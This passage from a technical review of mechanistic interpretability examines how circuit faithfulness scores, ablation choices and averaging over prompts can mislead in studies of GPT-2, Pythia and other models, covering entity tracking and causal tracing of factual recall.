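| | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The argument for the free pairing is that the published account of IOI never mentions places or objects, so scrambling that information should do no harm. This seems fair as a test of the account. But the free pairing raises the circuit's mean divergence almost ninefold, from 0.59 to 5.15, so the higher figure is a poor measure of how the circuit does under its original test. The original pairing better illustrates what an average can hide, because its mean is respectable but its maximum is 15 times as large.

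### What the worst prompts have in common

Under the original pairing, the model gives the right name on all ten of the worst IOI prompts listed in the paper, but the circuit repeats the subject. In one of them, Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital and Steven gives somebody a kiss. The model's top prediction for who gets the kiss is "Alicia", but the circuit's is "Steven".

Eight of those ten prompts involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and matter only when the object is romantic. This explanation is plausible but fits the data only loosely, because the dataset has just eight objects, three of them arguably romantic, and basketballs appear in four of the ten worst pairs under free pairing. It is safer to conclude that the object matters, which is consistent with the later experiment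 in which Zhang and colleagues corrected many of GPT-2 small's errors by replacing the object word.

For docstrings, seven of the ten worst free pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", which doesn't occur in the function it is supposed to complete. So components outside the circuit can evidently have a strong effect on the predicted parameter.

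The greater-than circuit matched the model much better. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its first choice was the same as the model's. The corrupted prompts always give a year ending in 01, which almost any ending can follow, whereas only five can follow 94. The replaced values therefore probably pull the circuit towards spreading its probability over many numbers, which raises the KL divergence most when the model concentrates on a few.

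The individual maxima may be unreliable. One free IOI pair has a reported KL of 13.35, but in the listed logits the circuit still ranks the right name first by more than one logit, which is hard to reconcile with so large a divergence. For the original pairing, the summary gives a maximum KL of 8.83, but the highest value listed for an IOI pair is 7.07.

### How many prompts a worst-case claim needs

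A sample's maximum also can't establish the worst case, because another sample may contain something worse. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead worked out how many pairs a researcher needs to bound a high percentile.

Suppose the aim is a KL value that at least 99% of all possible pairs stay below. The sample's own 99th percentile will be too low about half the time, so they add a safety margin and use, say, the 99.5th. In general, let p be the percentile of interest, ε the margin and n the number of independent pairs. The bound is the value at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ in the sample, counting from the smallest. It is high enough if fewer than that many pairs fall below the true percentile. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so the bound holds with probability

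P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1)

In one row of their table, p = 0.99, ε = 0.005 and a required confidence of 95% give a sample size of 1,049 pairs. The bound is then the sixth-largest value in the sample. About ten of the pairs should belong to the true top 1%, and the bound holds as long as at least six do. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder formula, would require 59,915 pairs for the same guarantee.

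The formula requires independent pairs, but the million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts on each side. Conservatively treating them as 1,000 independent pairs gives about 93% confidence for the same bound.

A bound on the 99th percentile also leaves the worst 1% of inputs unconstrained. That 1% could include all of GPT-2 small's errors on the original IOI prompts, so a circuit could meet the bound without reproducing any of them.

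*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee. Its algorithms search for circuits whose output provably stays within a set tolerance of the model's for every input within a small distance of chosen examples. This covers infinitely many inputs, but changing "drink" to "kiss" replaces a whole word and may well put the new input outside that distance.

### Prompts the stated algorithm should not solve

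Researchers can also write prompts for which the published explanation implies a definite result. The IOI circuit is supposed to output the name that isn't repeated, so it should fail when both names are repeated.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with 200 DoubleIO prompts and 200 TripleIO prompts. DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, so Mary and John both appear twice. TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts, but only on the full model.

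The table gives the average logit difference between the correct name and the subject's name. The last column covers the circuits that Nainani and colleagues built afterwards for the new prompts.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

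The model performs worse as Mary's name is repeated, though it still favours the right name on average. The circuit's performance barely changes, and on TripleIO its score is more than two and a half times the model's. The circuit therefore fails as an account of the model, even though a test of task performance alone would count it as a success.

Nainani and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the ablation and call it "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. The circuit includes the heads that detect repeated names, but only at the second "John", so the ablation replaces their output at the second "Mary". The later heads therefore receive the information that John is repeated but not that Mary is, so the circuit suppresses John and outputs "Mary".

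The attention patterns support this. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues restored the connections from the repeated mentions of Mary (10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO), the circuit's score fell, as the model's does, but somewhat too far. For DoubleIO, the extended circuit reaches 77% of the model's score, nearly as far from 100% as the original circuit's 129%.

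The stated algorithm, which removes duplicated names, can't explain how the model chooses when both names are duplicated. The isolated circuit also follows a slightly different rule. It suppresses the name at a position the researchers marked in advance, and in these templates that name is always the wrong answer. The two rules give identical results on ordinary IOI prompts, so no test on those prompts could have distinguished them.

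The list of heads carried over to the new prompts better than the algorithm did. Nainani and colleagues searched again for the important heads on these prompts and found the same 26, which they regard as evidence that the circuit generalises well. They also found that one of the previous-token heads attends mostly to whichever name came first. This may help explain how the model chooses, since the model does better on DoubleIO when that name is the right one.

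### Name order and ablation choices

The 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI also depends on the mix of prompts and on how they ran the test. The right answer comes first in half of the templates' possible name orders, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call this order ABBA, where A is the right answer and B is the subject. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. Miller and colleagues scored the two orders separately and found the circuit consistently more faithful on BABA.

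Circuits found by an automated method show the same difference. Rai and colleagues found one using only ABBA prompts, and it scored −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts. Both scores are very poor.

A likely reason is that the model handles the two orders differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working out which signals made each head attend where it did. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on name order, and heads received different signals in different clusters. In Pythia-160M, the wording of the prompt mattered more. If the model does handle the two orders differently, the 87% is an average over at least two somewhat different ways of doing the task.

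Miller and colleagues also changed the test while keeping the circuit fixed.

- When they ablated individual connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. This version is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had actually proposed.
- Ablating at every position lowered the score, and so did using values from another prompt instead of averages.
- The more prompts they used to compute the average activations, the higher the score.
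- Dividing first and averaging afterwards gave a substantially higher figure than averaging first.

A circuit's score can depend on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%. The ratios on the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

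The choice between components and connections can matter even more in other settings. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only those the search had selected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection look unnecessary, while setting it to zero destroys the information and makes the connection look essential. Earlier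 researchers had defined the correct circuit using zeros but searched for it using values from other inputs, and their three search methods seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both steps and had all three methods score individual connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Effects confined to part of a dataset

Averages can mislead about a single component as easily as about a whole circuit. Suppose ablating a component lowers the logit difference by 2 on BABA prompts but has no effect on ABBA prompts. With equal numbers of each, the average drop is 1, and a researcher would probably conclude that the component matters for IOI.

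*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, reports almost exactly this case. A sparse autoencoder feature seemed important across the IOI data as a whole but was active only on BABA prompts.

The note's other case involves steering vectors, fixed directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers one way. On a set of questions about gun rights, stronger steering smoothly raised the average probability of the target answer, but it pushed the answer the opposite way on a significant fraction of the individual questions. This is arguably worse than the IOI case, because someone relying on the average would expect the vector to work on questions where it backfires.

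The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. This would show that results differ across inputs, but not which inputs are responsible. The note also warns against removing examples until the variance looks small, which could amount to p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives the desired result). Removing examples this way would also introduce a new input filter.

A more direct solution is to report results separately for each group of prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, gives a separate robustness figure for each type of altered prompt, such as paraphrases and swapped names. This only helps if somebody has thought of the relevant grouping beforehand.

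### Faithfulness scores that rank the worse circuit higher

Geng, Zhang and colleagues found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) that inaccurate scores often also rank circuits in the wrong order, which limits their use even for comparing circuits.

They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the average KL divergence from the model. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, even when the model was wrong. For greater-than, they counted any valid number. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agrees with the model less often.

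The circuits were first made by swapping components or connections in and out of published ones, so that no search method could account for the results. The table gives the share of pairs misranked under each ablation. The acronym task is to predict the letters of an acronym.

| Task | Values from another prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
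| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For greater-than, faithfulness with zeros misranks about half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit does 25.5 percentage points worse on average. Part of the contrast between columns comes from the design, because Geng and colleagues always measured agreement using values from another prompt, which favours the first column.

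They then tested circuits from four automated search methods. When the ablation used values from another prompt, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs on the same four tasks, depending on the method. The average loss from a misranking was only one or two percentage points, or one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some misrankings may be due to chance. The swapped circuits are stronger evidence that serious mistakes occur, since 333 of their 2,879 misrankings under this ablation lost at least five points.

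Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate those altered inputs. S2 Hacking looks like an example, since the IOI circuit scores highly on DoubleIO because the ablation removed information.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which made success easier, but the check on new prompts makes it unlikely that the corrections were due to chance. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals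 may contain information that the circuit would not compute by itself, so the procedure can diagnose a bad ranking but can't replace the score.

The published circuits performed very differently in the same tests. The IOI circuit gave the model's answer on 99.0% of the test prompts, which were all ABBA prompts. The greater-than circuit gave a valid number on 99.7%, but the docstring circuit gave the model's answer on only 34.0%.

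## Entity tracking and the assumption of one mechanism per task

Every prompt in the original IOI data names two people, but the box task, another standard test, can list any number of objects. A short prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "key". To do this, it must link each object to its box, which researchers call entity binding, and then use the link to retrieve the right object. Studies of lists with two or three pairs found a single mechanism that explained the models' answers well. On lists of 20 pairs, that mechanism explains only a small part of what models do in the middle of the list.

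### How models retrieve an item from a list

The earlier studies concluded that models retrieve items by position. On this account, the model identifies box D as part of the first pair and then retrieves the object in that pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that the clearest evidence for this came from lists of two or three items. Studies of seven-item lists also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly. A list of two has no middle items, so prompts that short could not have revealed a problem with retrieving them.

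They proposed two additional mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the pair that contains the queried word, such as "pen" when asked where the pen is. In the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer. Models need a pointer like this because they read from left to right. In "the key is in box D", the model can't store anything about box D at the word "key", because "key" comes before "D". It can instead store a pointer to "key" at "D" and follow it when the question mentions box D.

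All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts to make the mechanisms' answers differ. In the first prompt of one pair, the bottle is in box C, the pen in A, the ball in Q and the rock in N, and the question is where the rock is. In the second, the bottle is in Q, the ball in A, the pen in C and the rock in N, and the question is where the pen is. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but, at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer, replaced the activations at the last word with those from the second prompt. The model's answer then depends on which information it takes from the copied activations.

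| Information the model uses | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position ("the third pair") | Q |
| The queried word ("pen") | A |
| A pointer to the answer ("C") | C |
| Nothing from the second prompt | N |

Given a list of 20 groups of three items, Gemma-2 2B followed position at the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups close to the indicated position, so the positional signal seems to be present but blurred. The lexical mechanism accounted for most of the remaining behaviour when the requested item came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism did when it came first. In two models tested on every list length from 3 to 20, position became less effective in the middle as the list grew. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

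They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from fitting the formula to Gemma's behaviour. On held-out data, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, where 1 is a perfect match. The older account, which puts all the probability on group p, scored 0.44. This was lower than the score for treating every group as equally likely, which was 0.50.

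The contrast between 0.95 and 0.44 exaggerates how much the lexical and reflexive mechanisms add. The older account scores poorly partly because it gets no credit for near misses. A formula with only the blurred positional term scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The scores also don't show how well a formula predicts the answer to a single prompt, because each distribution it had to match was the mean of 150 runs.

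The balance among the three mechanisms also depends on the input. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

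### How averaging merges two mechanisms

The usual methods of circuit discovery are poorly suited to finding such a mixture, because they return one circuit per dataset. They average each connection's scores over all the prompts and then, as Rai and colleagues explain, keep just enough of the top-ranked connections to reach a chosen faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Suppose one connection scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and another does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so both will probably enter the circuit, even though no prompt depends on both.

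Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately mixing tasks. They built datasets with equal numbers of prompts from two tasks, used a standard method (EAP-IG) to find circuits, and tested each circuit on the two tasks separately. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, so the mixed circuits were no larger than the single-task ones. The table shows faithfulness for arithmetic and the box task in Llama-3.1 8B.

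| Prompts used to find the circuit | On arithmetic | On the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit is useless for the box task, and the box circuit is nearly useless for arithmetic, but the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit dedicated to it. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect that it covered two unrelated computations.

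Averaging over a mixed dataset can preserve a mechanism that applies to fewer than half of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture of indirect object identification (IOI) and sequence-copying prompts was 88% as faithful on IOI as the dedicated IOI circuit when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and equally faithful at 40%.

With EAP, a cruder method, the merging didn't happen for two of the nine task pairs. In one of them, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on the box task, so EAP had in effect found a circuit for arithmetic alone.

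A mixed circuit is valid as a list of the connections that matter somewhere in the dataset, but it is a mistake to interpret it as one algorithm that the model runs on every prompt.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

Nobody would mix arithmetic with boxes by accident, but a single task might contain a similar mixture. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the length of the list, the wording or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each version using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from each related version. If Cᵢ is the circuit found on version i, and f(C, j) is the faithfulness of circuit C on version j, then

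shortfall = f(Cⱼ, j) − f(Cᵢ, j)

A circuit fails to transfer if it performs worse than the dedicated circuit by more than a margin allowed for chance. The table shows the number of pairs of versions across three models.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 | 21 |
| Box task | 28 | 70 | 3 | 101 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
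| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 | 136 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. But three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so we can infer little about the other tasks from the total. The test also treats large and small failures alike. In arithmetic, no shortfall exceeds about 0.03, which is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

Some failures in the box task are much larger. On lists of eight in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first box has a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on eighth-box questions scores 0.93. The paper's main text describes this as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results give the first-box circuit 0.80 on its own prompts. That circuit still scores 0.68 on the seventh box, so most of its drop comes between the seventh and eighth boxes. The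 eighth-box circuit, however, scores 1.22 on questions about the first box, which counts as a successful transfer.

List length matters too. Qwen's circuit for two-item lists scores 0.68 on eight-item lists, where the eight-item circuit scores 1.06. The eight-item circuit scores 1.98 on two-item lists, which passes because the test counts only shortfalls as failures. That seems too generous, because a circuit can outscore the model by ignoring information the model uses, as the IOI circuit did with GPT-2 small on prompts with extra repeated names. If overshoots also counted as failures, this pair and others like it would move from "one way" to "neither". But some of the overshoot may come from dividing by a small number, since Qwen gets only 67.8% of the two-item prompts right.

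Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence. Four are IOI pairs, three of which replace people's names with labels such as "Person X". The other three are box pairs that compare the eighth position with an earlier one. Two involve a middle position, which fits the finding that models rely less on position there. The third compares the first and last boxes in Llama and is harder to explain, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely mainly on position at both ends.

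The allowance for chance is also incomplete, because it covers variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. A second circuit found on fresh prompts of the same version might also have fallen short, and the transfer counts can't rule this out.

### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to group the prompts first and find a circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. In their implementation, they

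1. score every connection on every prompt,
2. mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of each prompt's total score,
3. compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster similar prompts together, and
4. run an existing discovery method on each cluster.

On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm was not given the task labels. The algorithm also largely separated the versions in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For four of those pairs, different clusters' circuits clearly covered different versions, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups produced a visible boundary for two pairs.

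On the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to specify how many versions each within-task dataset contained. When the algorithm set the number of clusters itself, it typically made ten for datasets with only two or three versions. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know the right number, and would still have to work out what the prompts in each cluster had in common and how to assign new prompts to clusters.

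A more basic limitation is that the clusters depend on the same scores that produce the circuits. If those scores vary for reasons unrelated to how the model does the task, the clusters may vary too.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Makou and colleagues found circuits that differed, but no reliable sign that the mechanisms did. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five words again, and it should repeat the target. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. With three fresh samples of words for each condition and five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

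The circuits looked specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in every model. It was also similar in size to the variation from repeating the circuit discovery within a band. A researcher with only one circuit per band would not have seen that variation.

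Despite these differences, each circuit worked almost as well on the other bands' prompts as on its own, with accuracy only two or three percentage points lower on average. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Only 1–2% of the connections found in just one condition appeared in all three samples.

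The average again obscures a difference between the two directions of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might well have counted this as a one-way transfer. Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry was mostly reversed. Size can't explain the one-way transfers in the box task this way, because all of those circuits had 5% of the connections.

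Makou and colleagues also swapped activations at the final word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as with swaps inside a band. This is good evidence only if the swap happens before the model has retrieved the answer. After that, the activations contain the answer, so the output would follow the swapped-in prompt whatever mechanism the model used.

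A more convincing check tested whether the method could find a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when they saw one cue and to answer from memory when they saw another. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The negative result on word frequency is therefore unlikely to be due to the tests being unable to detect differences. The models could still treat common and rare words differently in ways that connections between whole components can't show.

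These results are consistent with the ones on boxes, because changing word frequency leaves the copying problem the same, while lengthening a list can make a positional signal less useful. Together, the two sets of results show that finding different connections is weak evidence for a different mechanism.

### Components that recur everywhere

Inferring a shared mechanism from shared components would be equally risky. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the consistency and specificity of circuits for six tasks in five models. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across prompts, and specific if ablating it harms performance on its own task more than on other tasks.

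They found a circuit for each prompt, made up of the top 10% of parts, and defined the task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. The figures below are for EAP-IG.

| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
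| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits are described in terms of attention heads and MLPs, models seem to use nearly the same circuit on every prompt. But ablating an unrelated task's circuit hurts performance about as much as ablating the task's own circuit, so much of this consistency probably comes from components that the model needs for almost anything. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs.

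Neurons, by contrast, show little reuse across prompts. This could mean that the model uses a different mechanism for nearly every prompt, but it might also be because prompts contain different words and numbers, which activate different neurons. Neither level of detail shows how many mechanisms a task involves.

### Telling a different mechanism from a different graph

The overlap between two circuits depends heavily on how researchers find and compare them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts that both circuits contain divided by the number that either contains. They found an average overlap of 0.23 between the circuits that two methods produced for the same task, and 0.56 between one method's circuits for different tasks.

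Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that even tie-breaking can affect how similar two models appear. They compared two models that predict the next step of a simple logical proof, one of which had most of its weights set to zero. The models' top ten attention heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but much less when the choice was random. Groups of connections overlapped little in either case.

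A researcher therefore needs a baseline from repeating the circuit discovery on fresh prompts of the same kind. Rai and colleagues report that circuits found on two halves of the same version overlapped by 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of versions that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. An overlap of 0.5 is fairly close to the overlap between two circuits found for the same task, although it would look like a substantial difference without the baseline.

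Transfer tests are more informative than overlap if the circuits are the same size, overshoots count as well as shortfalls, and the researcher repeats the circuit discovery several times. Even then, a circuit may fail to transfer only because it left out a connection that was redundant on one set of prompts but necessary on the other. Combining repeated runs reduces this risk. When Makou and colleagues kept the connections found in most runs, accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

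If two circuits differ, a researcher can test whether the difference matters by ablating the parts found in only one of them. Sheng and Fu ablated components that appeared in the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, accuracy fell on the combined proofs and stayed largely intact on the single-rule ones, so the difference affected what the model could do. But when Li and Subramani ran a similar test on heads and MLPs, ablating the parts exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive parts reduced accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

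The best evidence comes from interventions on the full model, using prompts for which each proposed mechanism would give a different answer. The results then don't depend on which connections an algorithm kept. The evidence for several mechanisms in the box task is strong because it is based on which box the model names after a swap. The evidence is much weaker for most of the 86 one-way transfers, where nobody has yet done a comparable experiment.

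## Factual recall and correct answers reached in different ways

A language model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised where the author was born, or it may have learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Most research on how models recall facts keeps only the prompts that the model completes correctly and averages the two cases together. Without the wrong answers, this research also can't show whether the same parts of the model are just as active when recall fails.

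### How causal tracing works

The best-known account of factual recall comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the subject is the Space Needle and the correct answer is "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on each prompt in three ways.

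1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for the subject's tokens. The model loses track of what the subject is, and the right answer becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put one saved activation back, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the model continue from there.

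If P is the probability of the right answer in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Restoring an activation with a large indirect effect brings back much of the answer's probability by itself. Causal tracing is roughly the reverse of ablation, since it repairs one part of a damaged run instead of damaging one part of a normal run.

On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. This worked best at the last token of the subject's name, in layers centred on the 17th, where it raised the probability to 15.0% and so recovered about a third of what the noise had removed. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 percentage points, compared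 with 6.6 for the MLPs.

Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and recall them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. As further evidence, they edited the weights of one such MLP to change individual facts, for example so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

Every prompt in the averages had passed a correctness filter. Meng and colleagues took facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built, and let GPT-2 XL continue a template about each one. They kept the text if it named the right answer before any other capitalised word, and used the part before the answer as the prompt. This procedure yields 1,209 "known" facts for GPT-2 XL, and the published averages cover 1,000 prompts.

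Some of Meng and colleagues' individual traces differed a lot from the average. In the trace for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi", and the last word of the name hardly mattered. In another, no MLPs anywhere in the subject's name seemed decisive, and the model apparently guessed "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt. The best location also varied. When they picked the best ten-layer stretch of MLPs separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Picking the maximum each time inflates the higher figure, but probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

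### Sorting the correct answers

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, argue that a correctness filter doesn't isolate recall. They distinguish four scenarios:

- exact recall, where the model has memorised the fact and retrieves it
- heuristics, where it relies on a surface cue such as the nationality a name suggests
- guesswork, where it gives an answer of the right kind, such as a city, without any firm basis
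- generic text, where it isn't stating a fact at all

Three criteria separate these. The first is whether the prediction completes a fact, which requires an answer of a suitable type, such as a place for a prompt about a location. The second is whether the prediction is confident, meaning that it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.

The third criterion is whether the model relies on a cue instead of memory. Saynova and colleagues look for three signs of this: the answer overlaps with the subject's name, the model gives the same answer when asked where the name is common, or the model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject. They use the subject's Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact, because earlier work found that models are more likely to recall facts about popular subjects. They count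 a fact as probably memorised if its subject scores above 1,000.

They applied the cue and popularity tests to the 1,209 known facts.

| Subject's popularity | Cue detected | No cue detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| Not in the popularity counts | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| All | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

Of the prompts, 510 (42%) are likely to involve heuristics and 478 (40%) are likely to involve exact recall. Among the 510, 335 had a cue only in the prompt's wording, 155 only in a person's name, and 20 in both.

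These labels are uncertain in both directions. A cue shows that the model could have used a shortcut, but it may well have known the fact too for the 338 popular subjects. Some of the 478 may also be guesses. CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so Saynova and colleagues couldn't apply their confidence test to it.

However, some prompts are clearly unsuitable. In one type, somebody "professionally plays the sport of ice", which reveals the answer, "hockey", whoever the subject is. On 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the right answer more likely, and 18 of these had a cue in the wording. Eight prompts contain the word "not". In one of them, Louis Bonaparte's language "is not the language of the", which GPT-2 XL completes with "French". The filter marks this as correct because the expected word appears. These prompts arose because the model was allowed to write its own lead-in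 to the answer.

### Tracing each scenario separately

Saynova and colleagues then built new datasets, called PRISM, with a separate set of prompts for each scenario. Each model needs its own dataset because models differ in which facts they have learned and which cues they use. The table describes the dataset for GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Prompts and predictions | Samples | Distinct facts |
|---|---|---|---|
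| Exact recall | Popular real subjects, confident and correct, no detected cue | 1,322 | 191 |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects, confident, one type of cue | 8,352 | 1,868 |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subjects, not confident | 3,282 | 3,181 |
| Generic text | Shortened Wikipedia sentences | 1,000 | – |

They ran causal tracing on 1,000 samples from each scenario. They also divided each indirect effect by the size of the total effect to measure the share of the lost probability that came back. Without this step, a prompt where the probability falls from 80% to 10% can count for far more than one where it falls from 8% to 1%.

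Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name. For generic text and guesswork, the decisive states were in late layers at the last word of the prompt, where exact recall had only a small peak. For heuristics, no single position was decisive, although the end of the subject's name mattered more than for generic text. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave essentially the same results.

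This supports the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues in the cases where it should apply, because the middle-layer MLPs matter most when the model has probably memorised the fact and are not critical when there is no fact to recall.

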